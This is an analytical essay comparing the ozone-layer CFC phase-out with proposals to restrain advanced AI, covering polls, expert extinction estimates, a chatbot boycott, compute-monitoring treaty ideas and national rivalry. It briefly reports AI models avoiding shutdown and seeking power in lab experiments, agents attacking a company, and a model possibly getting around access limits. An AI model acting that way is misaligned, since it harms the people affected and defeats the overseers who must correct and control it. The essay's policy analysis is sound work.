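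Americans broadly support some kind of restraint on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But very few want to stop AI altogether, and most think the country has to develop it faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported on a September survey of 2,051 adults.

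NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a higher figure from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which found 83 percent in favour of regulating AI or slowing it down. That figure combines support for two policies, and someone could want safety rules without wanting slower progress.

Two-thirds of 2,064 adults polled in May said federal policy probably or definitely would not make sure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

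It is harder to tell how much priority people give the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, respondents could call every goal for AI policy very important, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. They did not have to rank AI against prices or health care. These polls show that voters approve of regulation, but not that they would vote against a senator who opposed it.

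### What experts believe about catastrophe

Individual experts' estimates of the risk from AI became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

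Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* cites a 2025 estimate of the risk from AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some higher ones. Surveys are a better guide to the field, because people who volunteer a number in public are probably more worried than most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about extinction, and their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

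| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, median | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 |
| AI authors in 2023, median | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
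| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no date |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |

The Academy's 1976 range for ozone loss, from 2 to 20 percent, was also wide, but everyone who used it was estimating the same quantity under the same assumption about emissions. The AI figures refer to different outcomes, dates and conditions, so an average of them would mean very little.

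### Haas's criteria applied to AI researchers

Peter Haas argues that experts form an epistemic community only if they share values, beliefs about causes, tests of validity and a policy aim. AI researchers partly meet each condition.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually develops its own successors. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

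Critics such as François Chollet expect diminishing returns or other limits to prevent a runaway process, and the academics in the study were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The study may also overstate the agreement among researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample probably over-represents researchers who take the idea seriously.

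A broader group of experts disagreed about which dangers to worry about most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose three areas of concern for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks. 26.8 percent of them chose it, only about twice the 12.5 percent expected if everyone had picked at random. Concentration of power and disinformation came next.

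AI researchers are much less able to test whether their concerns are valid than the ozone scientists were. Chemists could test their theory by measuring chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. AI researchers have comparable tests of capability, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, but no agreed test of whether a more capable system would escape human control. In laboratory experiments, models have learned to seek power and have acted to avoid being shut down, but researchers can accept those results and still disagree about what a future system would do outside the laboratory.

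Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey question was about the full automation of labour instead of human-level machine intelligence. Forecasts reflect expectations about politics as well as technology. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists gave low odds of a global catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Ozone modellers avoided having to predict politics by assuming constant emissions.

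AI researchers share general values but differ on the ones that would decide a policy, such as how much benefit to give up for safety and whom to trust with the technology. In 2023, leading researchers and company executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so this does little to distinguish AI researchers from other people. On trust, Pew's survey found that 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at companies.

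The 2023 statement did not propose a policy, so people who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside Sam Altman, whose company was building the most widely used chatbot. More recent evidence suggests some movement towards a common aim. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured making companies more transparent, although they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

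AI researchers come closer to agreeing on modest precautions than on how likely a disaster is. In 1976 the situation was almost the reverse, because ozone specialists agreed more about the theory than about what to do. Officials who wanted to act could still use the agreement on precautions, since a company can publish its safety tests whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent, but it would not help them decide how much progress to give up.

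### Who employs the experts

Molina and Rowland worked at a university and had no financial stake in CFCs. The main scientific doubts came from companies that sold them, so a legislator in 1975 could reasonably guess whose interests might be affecting their judgement.

With AI, the alarm comes partly from inside the companies. Hubinger and Amodei have raised it, and so has the safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

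Such warnings are hard to dismiss as self-serving, because telling the public that your employer's product might kill everyone is unlikely to help sell it. A sceptic could reply that the claim also makes the product sound very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Coxon, who had left, insisted that it was "not a marketing stunt".

Selection is a better reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded to develop AI without a catastrophe, and they attracted employees who already took that danger seriously. Their staff may therefore be more worried than academics because worried people applied for the jobs, not because of anything they have seen at work. But they also see the companies' systems before anyone else does, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

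The ozone theory was much easier for outsiders to check, because its data were public. Much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that develop it. In the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. University scientists would be unable to test those systems.

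Other experts work outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has compared the current path of AI development to Russian roulette. The superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their record of prediction, are another partial check on the experts' forecast. They thought a major AI disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, so the experts' forecast does not seem to be just a product of working in the field. But superforecasters read the same research as everyone else, so their agreement is not fully independent.

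### The boycott of ChatGPT

The closest equivalent to the aerosol boycott began early in 2026, when a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and cancel their subscriptions. According to Geo News (2026), the campaign's main grievances included political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and US immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* also described wider unease about who controls the technology.

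The campaign grew at the end of February. Anthropic and the Trump administration had failed to agree on terms for military use of Anthropic's AI, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that people in the United States uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app about four times as often on 28 February as the day before. US downloads fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent the next.

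Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, roughly doubled in two days, rising 37 percent on 27 February and 51 percent on 28 February. Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, 2026).

These are daily changes, so they do not show how many people left or whether they came back. The organisers' totals are hard to verify. Tom's Guide reported a claim of 700,000 commitments, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* later reported a claim of 2.5 million signatures. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Even if every signature had meant a lost user, the boycott would have lost OpenAI about 0.2 percent of them, whereas American use of CFC propellants fell by about 40 percent.

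The motives were also different. People who objected to military contracts or political donations may have cared about the safe use of AI in a broad sense, but the campaign was not mainly about losing control of AI. Someone who feared extinction would have had little reason to switch to Claude, whose maker employs Hubinger and is also racing to build more advanced systems. Switching would have been like changing to another brand of hair spray with the same propellant.

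### Why a chatbot is harder to replace

A shopper who bought a pump instead of an aerosol in 1975 got the same deodorant, usually for less money. Giving up a chatbot means doing without something useful or paying another AI company for a similar service. More than half of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey used chatbots, although 83 percent thought AI was bad for society. Of those who used AI at work, 43 percent did so without their employer's endorsement, presumably because they found it helpful. In the October poll, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally.

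Leaving an AI service also has a less direct effect than giving up CFC sprays did. Each can that people did not use kept a few ounces of gas out of the air. The catastrophes that AI researchers fear would come mainly from more advanced systems, which a company can keep developing after a customer leaves. If the customer was using a free version, leaving might save the company money. A participant in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* raised this problem and wondered whether the loss of investors' confidence would outweigh the savings on computing.

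The main way a boycott could slow AI development is probably by making it harder for companies to raise money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue. A lasting loss of paying customers could therefore hurt them, but it would have to be very large, since Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Birnbaum. Consumers also cannot boycott a system that a company keeps for its own research.

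People may have more influence over data centres, which house the computers AI companies need. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed building one in their community. Blocking a data centre limits a company's computing power even if residents keep using chatbots. But most opponents cited electricity costs, water use and noise, so a company that solved those problems might win them over without making its AI safer.

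## Whether the CFC case is a model for governing AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body that would halt unchecked work on advanced AI, cites the CFC phase-out as its precedent. The reasoning behind such appeals usually goes unstated, but it seems to be this:

1. Experts secured restrictions on CFCs without mass public pressure.
2. The conditions that let them do so also hold for AI.
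3. So expert-led governance can work for AI.

The conclusion is only that expert-led governance can work, and one success is enough to show that it can under the conditions in which that success happened. If premise 2 is false, expert-led governance of AI might still work, but the CFC case would give little reason to think so.

### Whether experts did it alone

Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 Antarctic expedition, rejects the first premise. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, she says she doesn't know whether anything would have happened on ozone if Americans had not given up spray cans. She thinks falling sales made powerful companies willing to consider alternatives.

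The episode also offers some evidence for her view. According to her book, which one of the hosts quotes, Americans bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973. A total that high would suggest that other spray cans replaced fewer than half of the CFC cans no longer being sold, and that shoppers caused much of the decline by giving up aerosols altogether.

Jehn, in a 2026 review of the Montreal Protocol, similarly says that pressure from citizens was the main reason Canada, the United States and the Nordic countries regulated early. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* calls public awareness and acceptance critical to the Protocol's success.

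*Lessons from Ozone* (2026) takes the opposite view and credits a binding treaty: "Millions of people did not read scientific papers and switch to pump-action hairspray." That is roughly right for the world, since by 1987 growth in other uses of CFCs had cancelled out the American decline. But it is wrong about the United States in 1975, where millions of people did switch after learning about the papers from television or newspapers.

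The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is better evidence for the first premise. Countries that had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) agreed to cut those too, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Solomon says there was almost no popular demand for this, since most people had never heard of the issue. She expected the US Senate to reject the amendment, but the Senate ratified it in 2022 by the required two-thirds majority, because environmental groups and the chemical industry both wanted it.

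Specialists secured the Kigali Amendment while the public paid no attention, but by then the Montreal Protocol had existed for almost thirty years and the companies had replacements to sell. The first premise is true of experts who already have a working institution and an industry on their side. AI researchers who want to slow development have no such institution or industry support.

### The conditions compared

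This section compares the American ban on CFC aerosols, and the treaty where relevant, with attempts to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. The conclusions would differ for other AI problems, such as biased hiring software.

| Condition | CFCs | Advanced AI in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific causal claim with a number | About 7% ozone loss at constant emissions | No agreed quantity to estimate | Different |
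| Dispensable first use | Hair spray and deodorant | No clear equivalent | Different |
| Cheap substitutes | Already on sale for most sprays | None known that does everything advanced AI might do | Disputed |
| Few producers | Six in the United States, about 15 worldwide | A few leading developers and chip factories | Similar |
| Agencies with legal power | Existing product laws covered sprays | Broad powers in the EU, a voluntary accord in Washington | Disputed |
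| Measurable compliance | Production records and air samples | Feasible for large data centres, hard for research | Disputed |
| Slow harm | About 0.1% of ozone a year | Estimates range from years to never | Disputed |
| Rivalry between states | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military | Different |

#### What a number would have to measure

The Academy's estimate linked tons of CFCs, which governments could limit, to the ozone layer, which people cared about. A ton of CFC-11 released in 1978 did about as much damage as one released in 1974, so a given limit in tons continued to allow about the same amount of damage.

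The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt development. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. But as algorithms improve, models trained within a fixed limit would still become steadily more capable. The draft therefore also bans AI research, though Scher admits that this ban looks hard to verify.

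Regulators can sometimes set a limit without knowing the probability of disaster, but knowing it matters much more when the restriction is expensive. The agencies in 1976 could act without a precise estimate because aerosol sprays were worth so little.

#### Substitutes and what people would give up

GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes Matthew Paterson of the University of Manchester, who says nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray. He was explaining why climate change is harder to deal with than ozone depletion, and the same contrast applies to AI. AI developers expect more capable systems to speed up medicine and much other work, and nobody can point to a cheap substitute that would do the same without the risk.

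In her history, Solomon calls it an urban myth that the CFC makers had their replacements ready, although this concerns refrigerants and solvents more than sprays. Her better example of a law passed before industry knew how to comply is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by 90 percent. Industry leaders told Congress that this was impossible. A General Motors engineer then followed a committee staff member into the men's room and told him that if Congress required a clean car, the carmakers would build one. Carmakers met the requirement a little late.

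A law can therefore push companies to develop a substitute that does not yet exist. But researchers have no agreed test of whether a much more capable AI would stay under human control, whereas engineers could test whether a car was clean by measuring its exhaust. A rule requiring companies to build only controllable systems would leave each company to judge its own compliance.

#### Few producers with more to lose

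In a short Effective Altruism Forum post marking the Montreal Protocol's anniversary in 2024, Tom Dlal called it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that CFCs were "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because there were few factories and simple substitutes, and so were a poor guide to AI. Someone replied that AI development is also concentrated, with a handful of leading developers in one country, and that governments could pause them fairly easily for a while.

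AI chip production is even more concentrated. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of every AI chip. A regulator might find those factories easier to watch than the 14 or so American CFC plants of 1973.

But concentration helps regulators mainly when the producers can afford to give way. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* says that because there were few companies, fewer actors had a veto. CFCs made up about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and it could sell the replacements, whereas advanced AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Solomon herself says that AI companies are thinking about the enormous amounts of money they could make, so more public engagement will be needed than there was for ozone.

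Scher illustrates the difference in scale by comparing a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. This exaggerates the difference, because the first figure seems to be a year's sales and the second is the value of a whole company. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $385 billion, which is 38 times the CFC market, or perhaps 13 times after adjusting for inflation. The gap is still large, even without counting the companies that use the chips.

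#### How inspectors would catch a cheat

Under the Protocol, governments report their production and trade every year, and a committee of ten countries reviews the figures, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Countries can also report their own failures and ask for help. But the atmosphere provides a check that no government controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen even though the treaty had banned the chemical since 2010, and investigators later traced the emissions to illegal production in China.

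AI has no equivalent of an air sample. Scher suggests several partial replacements.

- Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as a home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a town.
- Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips. To train a large model, each group has to exchange its results with the others after every step, so slow links make training very inefficient. Answering users' questions needs little communication, so ordinary use could continue.
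- A chip owner could declare what its chips had computed. Inspectors would then repeat a small part of the work elsewhere and compare the results.

These methods are at an early stage. If companies learn to train models across machines with slow connections, those connections will no longer be a safeguard. The draft treaty would cover any cluster equivalent to eight H100s. Such a cluster costs about $200,000 to $300,000, and Scher is unsure whether inspectors could find all the clusters that small. A ban on research would depend even more on informers and spies.

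Large training runs are therefore about as visible as CFC factories were. Small clusters and new algorithms are less visible, and unlike a leak of CFC-11, they leave no trace that scientists in other countries could measure.

#### Slow harm and second chances

The Protocol's first limits were too weak to stop CFCs from building up, but that did not matter much because governments reviewed and tightened them within a few years. According to the International Science Council, Sabel and Victor think people have drawn the wrong lessons from Montreal by neglecting how its institutions pushed parties to experiment and learn.

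Many proposals for governing AI copy the structure of the ozone treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes framework conventions, which are broad treaties whose details come later in protocols, as the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI, is a framework convention. Another proposal lists nine possible protocols, including protocols for sharing AI's benefits as well as controlling its risks.

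Starting small works only if the harm is slow enough to allow a second attempt. Ozone loss was slow enough, and even the unexpected Antarctic hole left time to respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI may need new kinds of institution, partly because it involves faster development, more varied actors and stronger competition. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. If he is right, a delay like the thirteen years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty would be too long. If progress is slow or levels off, as critics such as François Chollet expect, there may be enough time to start small.

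Solomon suggests asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades. A company can switch off an AI model on its own computers in minutes. But once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall every copy.

#### Rivalry and an unknown limit

The United States and Europe fought over CFC markets, but neither feared that the other would use CFCs to dominate it. The American government also expected to gain from cutting CFCs, so it had little reason to break its own rules. By contrast, a government may think that if it alone stopped developing AI, it would fall permanently behind.

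Jehn summarises the economist Scott Barrett's argument about climate treaties. If every country knew exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, each would have a reason to stay below the limit as long as the others did. When the limit is uncertain, each country is tempted to assume that it can safely pollute a little more. Scher describes AI as a problem with an uncertain limit, comparing it to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

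A made-up example shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose two states can each continue an AI project or stop. If only one continues, it gains an advantage worth 1 and the other loses 1. If both continue, the advantages cancel. Each project also adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 50.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 for each |
| One continues | +0.5 for that state, −1.5 for the other |
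| Both continue | −1 for each |

Each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had stopped. If p is the chance of disaster that each project adds, a state's gain from continuing is:

1 − 50p

This is positive at 1 percent and negative at 3 percent. An agreement would need inspections and penalties below 2 percent, but little enforcement above it, because each state would stop out of self-interest.

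Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, in effect assumes that the risk is above that line. Miotti writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of AI that certainly would do so, but governments disagree about what a given project might do, and a leader who thinks the risk is tiny will see mostly the advantage of going ahead.

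A rival country's position can also change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what climate campaigners could teach the AI safety movement, says that many campaigners had dismissed China as an obstacle after it refused binding targets for years. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The essay warns against making the same assumption about AI. One of Solomon's hosts suggested that China could move first, with a domestic ban on AI systems that cross certain red lines. But China gained an export industry from solar panels, and it is less clear what it would gain from such a ban.

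The Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members may transfer better to AI. Jehn doubts they would work for climate change, because fossil carbon goes into almost everything countries trade. Advanced chips are a narrow class of goods made by a few suppliers, so on this point AI resembles CFCs more than carbon. Countries that joined the Protocol late also received help from a fund that had collected $5 billion by November 2023. An AI treaty would probably have to offer something similar, such as access to existing models.

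### Laws, an accord and pauses

Federal agencies in 1976 could ban most CFC sprays under laws they already had. The European Commission is in the most similar position today. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can also test the models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

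Regulators do not always use the powers they have. From 1977 the EPA had a duty to protect the ozone layer, but it did almost nothing about refrigerants until the Natural Resources Defense Council sued it. The EU has already postponed another part of its AI law, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

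American states have acted on AI before Congress, as Oregon and Minnesota did on aerosol sprays. Illinois has SB 315, and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The New York law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not ban a class of product as the spray laws did. State AI laws may still lead companies to prefer a single federal rule, as Oregon's law did.

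The federal government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The outside auditor is an improvement on DuPont's 1975 pledge, which named no outside judge, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

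The scientific bodies for AI and ozone look more alike. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Protocol's panels also presented options without recommending policies. But those panels reported to governments that had already agreed to review binding limits in light of new information. Without such a commitment, a panel's report may have no more effect than the Academy's 1979 report on ozone, after which regulation stalled.

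Developers' own pauses are the best recent evidence that specialists can restrain AI without a law or a boycott. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The pause was expensive, and no regulator had ordered it.

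But the pauses were short, and OpenAI decided when to end them. They also followed an attack, whereas the spray ban came before anyone had observed ozone loss. Competition limits what a company will promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Competition also gave DuPont a reason to prefer worldwide limits to American ones.

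On this evidence, experts can get AI companies to disclose more and occasionally to pause for a few weeks. A restriction like the CFC ban would require using legal power to keep a leading developer from building a more advanced system, and nobody has done that yet.

### Whether AI has a spray can

The ban on non-essential sprays removed about half of American CFC emissions at little cost. A comparable rule for AI would need to remove a large share of the danger while taking away something people hardly value.

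Some current rules meet only the second requirement. From December 2026 the EU bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Few people will defend the banned products, but the ban does not address loss of control over AI. It is closer to the removal of vinyl chloride from spray cans, which protected people from a hazard other than ozone depletion.

Scher's proposed ban on the largest training runs meets the first requirement much better. If catastrophe would come from future systems, stopping them at the training stage would remove most of the risk. People could keep the chatbots they already have, just as they kept their refrigerators in 1978, and supporters could fairly say that nobody would miss systems that had never existed. But patients waiting for a treatment might miss a system that could have found it, and investors have paid for these systems in advance. No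 regulator could call these losses negligible, as the agencies called the loss of spray deodorant.

Restricting particular abilities is a middle course. OpenAI limits access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). This resembles the exemption for asthma inhalers, since a few users with a good reason have access and the public does not. But unlike CFCs that were never made, the restricted model exists, and it could be stolen or get around the limit on its own.

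Any definition of "non-essential" would also attract lobbying. Jehn describes how American farmers delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying fumigant, by several years. They won an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", although research had suggested that the chemical was fairly easy to replace. AI companies could claim disruption more plausibly, and could also cite national security.

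### What the case implies about catastrophe

Writers on AI risk draw two lessons from ozone. The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* offers encouragement, describing the belief that AI's path is inevitable as a "spell" that the ozone story can break. The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) honours people who helped to prevent a disaster, which implies that the danger was real and that someone had to act.

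The second lesson is better supported. A warning that people heed can look false afterwards, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence against whoever predicted it. Ozone loss stayed small partly because of the restrictions, so the ozone warning does not belong among the failed scares that people sometimes list to dismiss warnings about AI.

The ozone case also shows that a warning can be right about a danger but wrong about how it will happen. Molina and Rowland expected a gradual loss of ozone around the world, but chemistry they had left out caused a sudden loss over Antarctica. AI researchers who foresee a particular route to disaster could likewise be wrong about the route and still right about the danger. But getting the route wrong would not be evidence for their warning, since a false alarm would get the details wrong too.

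It is riskier to treat the first lesson as a forecast that society will heed AI researchers and that catastrophe is therefore unlikely. Society responded to the chemists because people petitioned, sued, stopped buying sprays and wrote rules. If enough people relax because they expect a similar response to AI, that response becomes less likely.

The forecast also depends on a case that people remember because it succeeded. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined, in 10 to 20 hours of research, 20 possible cases in which people had worked on a severe problem at least a decade ahead. It found no clear example, though six might qualify on further study. Its strict definition excluded problems that resembled ones people had handled before, so the CFC warning might not qualify, because specialists had just finished arguing about supersonic aircraft. Still, anyone who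 looks only at ozone will overestimate how often early warnings work.

MIRI was once more cautious about the comparison. Its *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) listed CFCs among the cases its researchers had examined too briefly to offer even initial thoughts on. By 2025 Scher cited the Protocol as an "interesting precedent", though only to show that an AI treaty would not be unheard of. Most AI treaty proposals rely more on arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from missile treaties and the chemical weapons convention, as well as civil aviation and climate science.

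Retellings make the success look easier than it was. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, but *MAGIC* describes the agreement as following that discovery. Only 24 countries and the European Commission signed that year, and the others joined over many years. The notes for Solomon's podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), instead say that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal two years after the discovery of the hole.

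Besides ozone, the experts GESDA interviewed cite the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the whaling moratorium and the European agreements on acid rain as successes. These agreements dealt with fairly narrow problems, and efforts on broad ones such as climate change have done much worse. AI could belong in either group. It resembles fossil fuel in that offices, hospitals and armies all use it. But training the most advanced models is a narrow activity, carried out by a few companies on chips from about three factories. The CFC case is more useful as a model for restricting that training than for governing AI in general.

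### Expert rule and public consent

Unelected officials announced the spray ban only two months after the Senate had rejected a similar one, which raises an awkward question about democracy. If officials restricted AI soon after legislators had rejected similar restrictions, an AI company facing them would call this expert rule against the will of elected representatives.

The officials had a good answer. Congress had passed the laws they used and could have changed them if it disliked the result. Opponents also had ten months to object between the agencies' proposal and the final order. As the IMOS task force had pointed out, current shoppers were mostly not the people at risk.

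AI regulators could give the same answer if they had a clear law behind them. Polls suggest that most Americans want AI regulated, so a restriction would have public support in principle. But that support does not settle how much medical progress to give up for a smaller risk, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question. Solomon told her hosts, who fear AI more than many people do, that they could not impose their values on others, because society decides based on its collective values.

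Who chooses the experts matters too. Peter Haas told GESDA that experts appointed by governments tend to offer the advice policymakers want, while an epistemic community is better placed to act as a real adviser. That independence is useful when officials would rather not hear bad news, but it also means that the advisers are unelected and nobody can dismiss them. A further difficulty is that many AI experts work for the companies they would help regulate.

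Leaving people out can also defeat an agreement in practice. Paterson recalls that five parties drafted the Copenhagen climate accord in 2009, and that countries they had not invited rejected it as illegitimate. An AI agreement between the United States, China and a few companies might be quicker to negotiate than a worldwide one, but its parties would be asking everyone else to accept a level of risk they had no part in choosing.
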